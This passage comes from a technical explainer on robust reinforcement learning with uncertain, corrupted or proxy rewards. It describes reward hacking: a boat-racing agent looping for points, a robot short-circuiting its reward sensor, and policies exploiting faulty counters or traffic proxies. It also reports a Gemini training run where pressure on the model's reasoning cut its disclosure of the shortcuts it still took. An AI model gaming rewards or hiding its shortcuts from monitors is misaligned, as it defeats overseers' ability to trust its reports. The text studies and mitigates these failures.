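When the discount factor is uncertain, the policy with the best worst-case return can also depend on how returns are scaled. Many researchers multiply returns by $1-\gamma$ to express them as an average reward per step, which never changes the best policy when the discount factor is known. In the example, A's scaled return is 1 at both ends of the range, while B's is 1.20 at 0.95 and only 0.36 at 0.99, so worst-case return now favours A. If the discount factor represents a real chance that the task will end, the unscaled returns are expected totals, which is a reason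 to use them. If it expresses a preference for earlier rewards, the designer has to justify the scale before relying on the worst case.

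## Guarding against bounded errors in the reward function

Bounded errors in the reward are easier to handle than bounded errors in the transition probabilities, because they leave a policy's occupancy measure $d^\pi$ unchanged. With the transitions fixed, the return of a policy $\pi$ is linear in the reward:

$$J(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The delivery robot's fast policy spends 4.17 discounted steps driving fast and 0.83 getting free, so each one-point cut in the reward for a fast trip lowers the policy's return by 4.17.

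### Why the reward-only problem is convex

Instead of searching over policies, one can search over occupancy measures. The ones that some policy can produce are the nonnegative solutions of a system of linear equations, one for each state:

$$\sum_a d(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

Here $\mu$ is the starting distribution. Each equation sets the visits to a state equal to the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. The solutions form a polytope. Dividing $d(s,a)$ by its sum over actions in state $s$ recovers the policy.

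For any reward function, the return is linear in $d$. The robust return is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave. Maximising a concave function over a polytope is a convex problem, so every local optimum is global. Uncertain transition probabilities would break this convexity, because they multiply the unknown frequencies in the constraints.

This argument does not require rectangularity. In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) prove that for convex and compact sets of rewards, some stationary policy achieves the best robust return, and that this return is the same whether the agent or the adversary commits first. So even an agent that knew the true reward in advance could not guarantee a higher worst-case return. For example, if a shared electricity price can lie anywhere in an interval and affects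 rewards linearly, learning the price from early rewards may help at some prices but cannot raise the worst-case return.

Convexity matters here, as it did for the fork with two candidate transition models. If the set contains only two reward functions, an agent that sees its rewards may be able to tell which one is true and guarantee a higher return than any stationary policy can. If the agent never sees its rewards, adding the mixtures of the two functions to the set doesn't change any policy's worst-case expected return, because expected return is linear in the reward function and so is minimized at one of the original two.

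### A penalty in place of an adversary

When the reward set is rectangular by state, a penalty on the policy can replace the adversary. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, proved this using duality for convex programs, but the main step is short. Let $r_0$ be the nominal reward and $\mathcal{R}_s$ the set of possible errors at state $s$, with one number for each action. The robust backup for a fixed policy is

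$$v(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r_0(s,a)+\min_{e\in\mathcal{R}_s}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e(a)+\gamma\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a\mid s)P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Only the middle term involves the adversary. The support function of a set gives a vector's largest inner product with any member of the set, $\sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(y)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{R}_s}\sum_a e(a)\,y(a)$, so the middle term is $-\sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(-\pi_s)$, where $\pi_s$ is the vector of action probabilities in state $s$. The robust value is therefore the ordinary value with a regulariser $\Omega_s(\pi_s)=\sigma_{\mathcal{R}_s}(-\pi_s)$ subtracted at every step. A regularised MDP has this form, so the two problems are the same.

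The penalty depends on the policy but not on the values of later states, so policy iteration converges as fast as in an ordinary MDP. If the transitions are also uncertain, the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function.

If the reward errors in a state satisfy $\|e\|_2\le\alpha$, the adversary's worst choice is an error vector pointing opposite to the vector of action probabilities $\pi_s$, and the penalty is $\alpha\|\pi_s\|_2$. For a ball of radius $\alpha$ in another norm, the penalty is $\alpha$ times the dual norm of $\pi_s$. An $L_1$ ball therefore gives $\alpha$ times the largest action probability, and an $L_\infty$ ball gives $\alpha$, because the probabilities sum to 1.

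The last case can make robustness irrelevant to the choice of policy. Suppose every reward may be wrong by up to 0.1, independently at every state-action pair, and the discount factor is 0.99. The worst case subtracts 0.1 at each step, which lowers every policy's value by $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$, so the best policy doesn't change.

Interval errors can change which policy is best if their sizes differ between state-action pairs. For the delivery robot, an error of up to 1.5 at every pair lowers all values by 7.5, so driving fast is still best. If only the reward for a fast trip is uncertain by 1.5, the guaranteed value is 43.75 for the fast policy and 45 for the slow one, so the robot should drive slowly. In both cases the penalty is an average of fixed amounts, weighted by the action probabilities, so a deterministic policy remains optimal.

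A joint bound on the errors in a state can make randomising worthwhile. Take a single decision between actions with nominal rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, where the two errors together lie in an $L_2$ ball of radius 0.5. A policy that plays the first action with probability $p$ guarantees

$$0.8+0.2p-0.5\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

The best choice is $p\approx 0.65$, which guarantees about 0.561. Always playing the first action guarantees only 0.5, since the adversary can use its whole budget to lower that action's reward. Against the mixed policy, the worst error lowers the two rewards by about 0.44 and 0.24, leaving both actions worth 0.561. If the nominal rewards are right, the mixed policy has an expected return of 0.93, compared with 1 for always playing the first action.

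Derman and colleagues also derive a policy gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy improve the robust return fastest. With an $L_2$ ball, the gradient subtracts $\alpha\,\pi(a\mid s)/\|\pi_s\|_2$ from the robust estimate of each action's value, so the penalty is larger for actions the policy chooses more often. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), the extended version, points out that estimating this gradient requires samples only from the nominal model, whereas earlier robust policy-gradient methods had to sample from several candidate models. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same duality to avoid solving the adversary's problem directly for an objective that accounts for reward shaping.

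### Which errors entropy and KL penalties cover

Many popular algorithms already regularise the policy. Maximum-entropy methods add a bonus for randomness, usually to encourage exploration, and other methods penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy $\pi_0$. One can work backwards from each regulariser to find the reward errors it guards against.

For each action in a state, Derman and colleagues give an interval of errors that reproduces the penalty:

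| Penalty at state $s$ | Permitted error in the reward for action $a$ |
|---|---|
| Negative entropy, $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ | at least $\ln\big(1/\pi(a\mid s)\big)$ |
| KL divergence, $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$ | at least $\ln\big(\pi_0(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)\big)$ |

These intervals depend on the policy. Suppose the reference policy picks each of two actions half the time. If the agent plays the first with probability 0.9, the KL interval lets that action's reward fall by up to 0.59, while the other's must rise by at least 1.61. If the agent instead plays both equally often, neither reward may fall at all. A designer who starts with a fixed list of plausible rewards therefore can't treat these intervals as the range of plausible rewards.

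For the KL penalty there is also a set that stays fixed as the policy changes. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, start from a penalty of strength $1/\beta$ and derive the permitted reductions $\Delta(s,a)$ in the reward:

$$\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta\Delta(s,a)}\le 1\quad\text{for every state }s.$$

This set contains all the policy-dependent intervals and gives the same worst-case return, but it allows one reward to be cut only if another is raised. With two equally likely reference actions and $\beta=1$, cutting one reward by 0.5 requires raising the other by at least 1.05, and neither reward can be cut by 0.69 or more. Cutting both rewards by 0.1 is therefore outside the set. That change wouldn't affect which action is best, but it would lower the return, so the regularised objective is not guaranteed to be a lower bound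 on the return under that change.

The worst-case rewards for the best regularised policy make every action it uses equally attractive. In the earlier one-step choice, a KL penalty with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference leads the agent to play the first action with probability 0.55. The worst case lowers that action's reward from 1.0 to 0.905 and raises the other's from 0.8 to 0.905. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world where reaching a pill gave a reward of 5 and entering water gave −1. Next to the pill, the worst case lowered the reward for moving towards it and raised the reward for stepping towards the water.

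An entropy bonus and a KL penalty with a uniform reference differ only by a constant, so they lead to the same policy, but the constant affects the robustness guarantee. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the worst-case rewards under a plain entropy bonus are never below the original rewards, so the bonus appears to protect only against increases. This explains some puzzling conclusions in earlier work, including the suggestion that stronger regularisation could make a policy less robust. With the KL penalty, stronger regularisation protects against a larger set of reward changes, as expected.

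A similar duality holds for any objective that is concave in the occupancy measure, including objectives used for imitating an expert. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, show that the regularised policy is also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for a particular worst-case reward. Under a technical condition, this reward has the form

$$r_V(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

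for some function $V$ of the state. Being optimal for such a reward is a weak distinction, however. Along any path, the discounted terms cancel and leave only $V$ at the starting state, so every policy has the same return. The useful part of the result is the lower bound on the return for other rewards in the set.

Eysenbach and Levine prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the maximum-entropy objective equals a worst case over a set of rewards, which again depends on the policy. They also tested a simulated robot that pushed a puck to a goal. The maximum-entropy policy used many routes, some of which still worked after the experimenters added an obstacle, while the deterministic policy from standard training almost always hit it. But an obstacle changes the transitions, and the theory gives only a lower bound for such changes. That bound requires training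 on a different reward, built from the logarithm of the original and the randomness of the next state.

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no nonzero penalty that depends only on the policy and the nominal transitions can equal the loss from transition errors for every reward function. If all rewards are zero, for example, changing the transitions doesn't reduce the return, but the penalty is still nonzero.

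### Errors that share a budget across states

State-by-state bounds allow the worst error to occur in every state at once. Gadot and colleagues instead put a single $L_p$ ball of radius $\alpha$ around the whole reward table, so an error in one state leaves less room for errors in the others. The robust Bellman operator is then too pessimistic, as it is with coupled transition errors, because its fixed point is the robust value for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the ball.

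Since the return is the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward, the argument used for one state also works for the whole table. With $q$ defined by $1/p+1/q=1$, the loss depends on the reward set as follows:

| Reward set | Loss relative to the nominal return | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| An interval for each state-action pair | $\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,\alpha_{s,a}$ | Avoids pairs with uncertain rewards |
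| An $L_p$ ball for each state | $\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\alpha_s\|\pi_s\|_q$ | Mixes actions within a state |
| One $L_p$ ball for the whole table | $\alpha\|d^\pi\|_q$ | Spreads visits over states and actions |

Gadot and colleagues call the last penalty frequency regularisation. Suppose a deterministic policy divides 100 discounted steps equally among 100 states. If a separate $L_2$ ball of radius $\alpha$ bounds the reward errors in each state, the loss is $100\alpha$. If a single ball of the same radius bounds the errors across the whole reward table, the loss is only $10\alpha$.

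For $p=2$, the adversary lowers the reward at each pair in proportion to how often the policy visits that pair. As $p$ approaches 1, it concentrates the reduction on the most visited pair. At $p=\infty$, it lowers every reward by $\alpha$ and the best policy stays the same, as in the first example above.

The penalty favours variety even when variety has no other benefit. For the delivery robot with $p=2$, the slow policy loses $5\alpha$ and the fast one only $4.25\alpha$, because the fast one spends some of its time stuck. This smaller penalty is correct if a shared error budget describes well what may be wrong with the rewards, but it is not a reason to want a robot that gets stuck.

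To evaluate a policy, one computes its occupancy measure, subtracts the corresponding worst error from the reward, and uses the ordinary Bellman equation. Improving a policy one state at a time doesn't work, because a new action in one state changes how often the policy visits other states, which changes the error to subtract. Gadot and colleagues use policy gradients instead. For $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, they prove that the method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust return in a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. The comparable bound they cite for uncertain transitions is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$.

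In a small tabular problem, the test rewards came from a Gaussian distribution with correlated errors, and the agent had no information about this distribution. Over the worst 5% of 1,000 draws, the shared ball gave a higher average return than separate balls for each state, and its results were less sensitive to the choice of radius.

They then added a third network, which estimates visit frequencies, to an algorithm with one network for the policy and one for its value. The tests used Ant and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Each environment had a penalised zone that stayed fixed during training and moved during testing. When the zone had moved far, the new method beat both PPO and domain randomisation, which trains on many varied rewards. It also beat PPO under the original reward. Regularisation often improves ordinary performance too, so the improvement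 may not come from robustness alone. The experimenters chose the shifts by moving the zone, without matching them to the norm ball, so the tests measure how well the policies transfer but don't check the guarantee.

Ashlag and colleagues study a related penalty based on the entropy of the states a policy visits. State entropy can spread visits over several good routes, whereas action entropy mostly adds noise around one. The corresponding reward set also links errors across states. In their experiments, state entropy helped when an obstacle blocked a route and did no harm under smaller, more uniform disturbances. Its benefit was more sensitive than that of action entropy to the number of trial runs used to evaluate the policy, because state frequencies are harder to estimate from a few runs.

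### When only a few rewards are wrong

Sometimes a designer expects a few large errors instead of many small ones. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) allows the parameters of at most $D$ states to differ from their nominal values. Each of those states has its own uncertainty set. The model is the ordinary MDP when $D=0$ and the usual rectangular model when $D$ equals the number of states.

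If errors occur independently and we know how likely they are, we can choose $D$ by calculation. Let $m$ be the expected number of states with errors. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the actual number is no more than

$$m+\tfrac13\ln(1/\delta)\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18m}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

If each of 100 states has a 2% chance of an error, the expected number of wrong states is $m=2$. The upper bound on that number at 95% confidence is 6.6, so protecting against six wrong states is enough. The calculation doesn't apply if one cause, such as a faulty price list, could make many rewards wrong together.

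When only rewards can be wrong, Mannor and colleagues prove that the best policy can be found in polynomial time, provided that each state's uncertainty set is easy to optimise over. For a given occupancy measure, each state's loss is the amount the return would fall if that state's rewards took their worst values. The adversary picks the $D$ states with the largest losses. Each loss is convex in the occupancy measure, and so is the sum of the $D$ largest, so the agent's problem is still convex. If the uncertainty sets are polyhedral, it is a linear program.

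With uncertain transitions, solving the same model is NP-hard, even if each state's uncertainty set is a line segment between two points. An error in one state's transitions changes how often the process visits other states, so the total loss is no longer a sum of separate losses for each state.

Mannor and colleagues also consider an adaptive version, in which errors can depend on what has happened so far and the agent sees each one after it occurs. A storm on a helicopter's route is one example. Here $D$ limits the number of steps with errors rather than the number of states with errors. The algorithm includes the number of remaining errors in the state and works backwards from the final step, comparing the nominal outcome with the worst outcome that uses up one error. This is tractable even when the transitions are uncertain, but only if the agent can recognise an error when it happens.

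The polynomial-time result for fixed errors in rewards depends on allowing randomised policies. Suppose each of two actions leads to a prize of 1, and at most one prize may be worthless. Tossing a coin to choose between them guarantees an expected reward of one half, while any deterministic choice could earn nothing. A designer may still need a deterministic policy, for instance if staff must follow a fixed procedure.

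Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) prove in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* that finding the best deterministic policy is strongly NP-hard, even with two stages and only one reward that may be wrong. In their construction, the process first moves at random to one of $3n$ intermediate states, with probabilities proportional to given whole numbers. The policy then sends each of these states to one of $n$ final states, each worth 1, and the adversary reduces one final reward to 0. To guarantee an expected reward of $1-1/n$, the policy must make all the final states equally likely, which means splitting the whole numbers into $n$ groups with equal sums. A randomised policy achieves the same guarantee by sending every intermediate state to each final state with probability $1/n$.

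For the two-stage problem, Wu and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that achieves nearly one fifth of the best possible guarantee. With more stages and more possible errors, no efficient algorithm can always achieve a fixed fraction of the best possible guarantee unless P = NP.

### Small errors around a roughly right reward

All these methods guarantee a minimum return for every reward function in the set. This guarantee is most useful when the nominal reward is roughly right and the errors are comparable in size to the differences between good options. In the one-step choice between 1.0 and 0.8, the first action remains the best choice up to an $L_2$ radius of 0.2. The agent chooses it 65% of the time at a radius of 0.5 and 54% of the time at a radius of 2, where the guaranteed return is only $-0.51$. As the radius grows, the policy approaches equal probabilities for the two actions,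 because the nominal reward provides less and less information about which is better.

The set also has to contain the intended reward. In the earlier case of the scratched floor, where the recorded reward is 12 and the intended one is 5, a radius of 1 provides no protection. The robust policy still drives fast, which earns 20.8 under the intended reward, compared with 45 for driving slowly. A set that included 5 would lead to the right choice, but the designer would choose it only if they already suspected that the reward might be wrong by that much. Tuning a penalty for good training performance doesn't solve this problem either, because the tuning uses the recorded reward.

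*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar point about language models trained on a reward learned from people's judgements. A KL penalty limits the damage from errors in this proxy reward by keeping the policy near a reference model, but "it does not repair the proxy itself".

Some plausible sets of reward errors have no known equivalent penalty. The equivalence between robustness and regularisation covers sets that are rectangular by state, meaning that the errors in each state vary independently, and Gadot and colleagues extend it to a norm ball shared across states. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) studies another kind of coupled set, in which the training reward is a proxy correlated with the true one, and states that the existing analysis of robustness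 as regularisation does not cover it.

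## Handling rewards that are corrupted, mis-stated or learned

A ball around the nominal reward suits many small errors, but the errors that do the most harm are often large and confined to a few states. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored well but lost every race. They considered assuming that the true reward is within some small distance of the observed one, but dropped this assumption because all their examples violate it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set aside constant bounds on this distance for the same reason.

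Training increases the effect of such errors, because the policy learns to visit states where the recorded reward is too high. Suppose the delivery robot's ordinary policy drives fast, earns an average of 10 points per step and spends one step in 1,000 in a loading bay. A faulty counter there records 20 points per step when the true reward is 0. Under the ordinary policy, the error averages 0.02 points per step. A policy trained on the recorded reward parks in the bay, where the error is 20 points at every step. An $L_\infty$ ball that includes this error needs a radius of 20, which lowers every policy's value by the same 100 points, so the robust policy still parks in the bay.

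What can be done instead depends on what the designer knows about the source of the error.

### Noise with known error rates

The easiest case is a noisy sensor whose error rates are known. Suppose it reports a true reward of 1 as 0 with probability 0.3, and a true reward of 0 as 1 with probability 0.2. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each report with a surrogate reward that is right on average. If a report of 1 scores $x$ and a report of 0 scores $y$, this requires

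$$0.7x+0.3y=1,\qquad 0.2x+0.8y=0.$$

The solution is $x=1.6$ and $y=-0.4$. With more reward levels, the error rates form a confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $c_{jk}$ is the probability that the sensor reports level $j$ as level $k$. If $C$ has an inverse, the surrogate rewards are $C^{-1}R$, where $R$ lists the true levels. Wang and his co-authors prove that with these rewards, Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, still converges to the optimal values.

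The correction isn't always needed. In this example, the average report is $0.2+0.5r$ for a true reward $r$, so in a task that never ends the raw reports rank policies correctly. They can rank policies incorrectly if there are more than two reward levels, or if the agent can end the task. In CartPole, a simulated balancing task, the agent earns 1 point for every step until the pole falls, and an error turns this into −1. If errors are frequent enough, the average reported reward per step is negative, and the agent gets the highest reported total by dropping the pole quickly. At a noise level of 0.7, DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, averaged 17 points out of 200 with raw reports and 186 with surrogate rewards. At 0.1, ordinary Q-learning did about equally well with either.

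The corrected rewards have higher variance. A true reward of 1 becomes either 1.6 or −0.4, with a variance of 0.84, compared with 0.21 for the raw reports. The bound on the number of samples needed grows by a factor of $1/\det(C)^2$, which is 4 here and would be 100 if both error rates were 0.45. When the two rates add up to 1, the reports contain no information about the reward.

If the error rates are unknown, the agent can estimate them by collecting repeated reports for each state-action pair and treating the most common one as true. This requires the true reward to be deterministic, because otherwise the agent can't tell real variation from noise. At a noise level of 0.3 on five Atari games, surrogate rewards raised average scores by 120% when the rates were known and by 81% when they were estimated. With estimated rates, they scored lower than raw reports on two games, Phoenix (2,589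 against 2,600) and Seaquest (262 against 409). *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals.

These methods assume that error rates are the same in every state. They can't correct the counter in the loading bay, because it reports 20 every time and a majority vote therefore returns 20.

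### When the reward channel is corrupted

Everitt and his co-authors model this kind of error with a corrupt reward MDP. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1 and a corruption function $C_s$, and the agent observes only

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

One of their examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In the shower, $C_s$ maps every true reward to 1, while in a normal room it leaves the reward unchanged.

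They judge agents by their regret in true reward because worst-case return can't distinguish between policies here. If every true reward function is possible, one of them is zero everywhere, so all policies have the same worst-case return.

Their no-free-lunch theorem applies when rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and the class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible problems includes every true reward function and every corruption function. For every policy $\pi$, starting state and number of steps $t$,

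$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\max_{\pi'}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi').$$

Here $\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M},\pi)$ is the largest regret of policy $\pi$ over the class $\mathcal{M}$. No policy can have a worst-case regret less than half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each problem with a mirror image, in which the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function is adjusted so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects a true return of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first problem, it collects $t-G$ in the second. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest returns any policy can get in the first problem. The agent's regret is $M-G$ in the first problem and $(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$ in the mirror image. The two regrets add up to $M-m$, so at least one is $(M-m)/2$ or more. Choosing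 the problem with the largest gap $M-m$ gives the theorem.

Any positive result therefore needs an assumption about where corruption can occur. Everitt and his co-authors assume that a known set of states is safe and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. Even this may not be enough for an agent that learns only from its own rewards. They construct problems in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, and most states are fairly good, yet an agent that maximises observed reward has an average regret of $1-1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states not known to be safe and the maximum regret is 1. A Bayesian agent, which treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one, can do just as badly. Both agents learn about a state's reward only while they are in that state, so they get no evidence that an inflated reading is wrong.

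One remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. Everitt et al. prove that the agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer because at most $q$ observations are wrong. With one corrupt state, observations from three states are enough.

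This works if the fault lies in the sensors at a particular place. But if the person in the kitchen is wrong about showers, the robot will get the same wrong answer everywhere. Which states the feedback covers also depends on its source. Careful human evaluations given in the lab can cover any state, whereas watching what a person does mainly reveals the value of nearby states.

When such feedback isn't available, the agent can randomise among good options, a method known as quantilisation. It visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Suppose at most $q$ of $|\mathcal{S}|$ states are corrupt, the agent can reach and stay in any state, and for every $\delta$, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below $\delta$. Setting $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}$ then limits average regret to

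$$1-\big(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal{S}|}\big)^2.$$

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, this is about 0.06.

Everitt and his co-authors tested quantilisation in a grid world with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each. With four good tiles, Q-learning averaged a true reward of 0.009 and the quantilising agent averaged 0.77 at $\delta=0.8$. With only one good tile, the quantilising agent averaged 0.05 at the same setting and 0.38 at $\delta=0.2$. The method depends on good options outnumbering corrupt ones. Choosing actions at random does not solve the problem, because random actions also lead to the corrupt state if most actions lead there.

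### Asking the designer

Rewards may also be wrong because the designer knows what they want but can't easily put numbers on it. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start with a range for every reward and ask the designer questions such as "Is the reward for this action at least 8?" They choose the policy by minimax regret over all the reward functions that remain possible.

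Suppose the designer of the delivery robot knows only that a fast trip is worth between 5 and 12 points. The fast policy is then worth between 20.8 and 50, and the slow one 45. Driving slowly falls at most 5 short of the best policy, while driving fast can fall 24.2 short. Under Regan and Boutilier's method, the designer says whether the reward is at least the midpoint of its range, here 8.5. A designer who cares about the scratched floor and would value a fast trip at 5 says no. Driving fast is better only if a fast trip is worth more than 10.8, so driving slowly is now known to be best even though the exact reward is still unknown.

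As with an uncertain discount factor, ordinary dynamic programming can't compute minimax regret here, because the same reward function must apply throughout. Regan and Boutilier instead compare the policy with a short list of alternatives, each pairing a possible reward function with its best policy. They find the alternative that outperforms the current policy by the largest margin, add it to the list and recompute the policy, repeating until no new alternative has a larger margin than those on the list. The search is slow in large problems, but they found a faster approximation whose average error in minimax regret was well under 10%.

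The method chooses questions by multiplying the width of each reward's range by how often the current policy, or its strongest rival, visits that state-action pair. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, this found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the ranges still had 68% of their original total width. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, with 900 state-action pairs, regret fell to almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs. When policies were chosen by worst-case return instead, with questions selected in the same way, the questions covered 68% of the pairs.

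The method assumes that people answer its questions correctly. They may instead rate a state highly because it leads to other good states, even though the question is about its immediate reward. Regan and Boutilier point out this problem but don't solve it.

### Proxies that stop tracking the intended reward

The designer often has a proxy that agrees well with the intended reward on ordinary behaviour, such as a reward model learned from human judgements. Low error on the training data doesn't ensure low regret, because the error is an average over the behaviour in that data, and the optimised policy may behave differently. The counter in the loading bay has an average error of 0.02 in data from the ordinary policy, but the robot loses its entire income when it is trained on the counter.

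Laidlaw and his co-authors call a reward function a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $c$ with the true reward over the state-action pairs that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. To prevent it, they maximise

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\sigma\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average reward per discounted step, $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation under the base policy. $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy, each scaled to sum to 1. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2=\sum\mu_\pi^2/\mu_0-1$ is large if the new policy often visits state-action pairs that the base policy rarely visits.

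The penalty follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. After rescaling both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, the proxy equals $c$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times an error uncorrelated with it. Changing the policy can raise the average of that error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the proxy gain is $g$ standard deviations, the true gain is therefore at least

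$$\frac{1}{c}\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

standard deviations of the true reward. The bound holds only for policies that never visit a pair the base policy doesn't visit.

For the delivery robot, the recorded and true rewards have a correlation of 0.99 under the ordinary policy. Parking in the bay raises the recorded reward by 2.23 standard deviations. But the ordinary policy is in the bay only one step in 1,000, so $\chi^2$ is 999 and the penalty is 4.45. Because the penalty exceeds the gain, a robot maximising the penalised objective would not park there. The lower bound on the true gain from parking is −2.24, close to the actual value of −2.23.

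Laidlaw and his co-authors compared this penalty with the usual KL penalty on actions in several simulated tasks. In traffic control, the proxy was average speed, while the true aim was short commutes. Without a penalty, the controlled cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic moved freely. The proxy for managing a pandemic left out political costs, and the one for insulin dosing put too much weight on the price of insulin. In the language-model task, a small reward model was the proxy for a larger one. The figures below are true rewards, so higher is better.

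| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

The KL penalty failed in the glucose task because slightly lower insulin doses at each step add up to dangerous glucose levels, even though each action is close to the base policy's. For a language model that gives one reply per prompt, penalising actions and penalising visits are equivalent, so the methods differ only in their choice of divergence. The table reports the best penalty strength for each method as judged by the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have in practice.

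*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* computes the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation $c$, again in standard deviations:

$$c\,g-\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

A neural network estimates how much more often the new policy visits each pair than the base policy does. The paper found that the original implementation trained this network too little, so policies still reached pairs that the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be anything. Training the network longer reduced such visits. The correlation is also unknown, so the paper searched for the values that gave the best worst-case return and chose values between 0.3 and 0.9. That search provides no evidence about the intended reward. Getting such evidence would again require scoring some of the base policy's behaviour by hand.

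In a recent training run at Google, a model's written reasoning became a worse proxy for its behavior. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61% during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, while in a comparable run without this pressure it stayed roughly constant. Both runs were small, and neither contributed to a released model.

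### Reward models for language models

Even without further training, choosing outputs by their score can favor those that a reward model overrates. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model writes $N$ replies and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A kind of reply that occurs once in 1,000 samples has a 1% chance of appearing among 10 replies and a 63% chance among 1,000. If the reward model greatly overrates that kind of reply, a larger $N$ makes the result worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the score that is small for typical replies and large for unusual ones. The aim is a score that seldom exceeds the true reward and is close to it for good replies.

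Another approach trains several reward models and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) reviews three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three models score one reply 9, 9 and 3, and all score another reply 6. The first reply ranks higher by the mean (7 to 6) but lower by the minimum (3 to 6). Its scores have a variance of 8, so it also ranks lower by the third method if the multiplier is above 0.125.

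The paper proposes predicting a distribution of rewards for each reply and deriving a single score from it. For example, the score can be the worst case when an adversary may alter the distribution, subject to a penalty of $\tau$ times the KL divergence. By a standard duality result, this worst case is $-\tau\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\tau}]$. If the distribution is normal, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$, so the variance rule is a robust score in that case.

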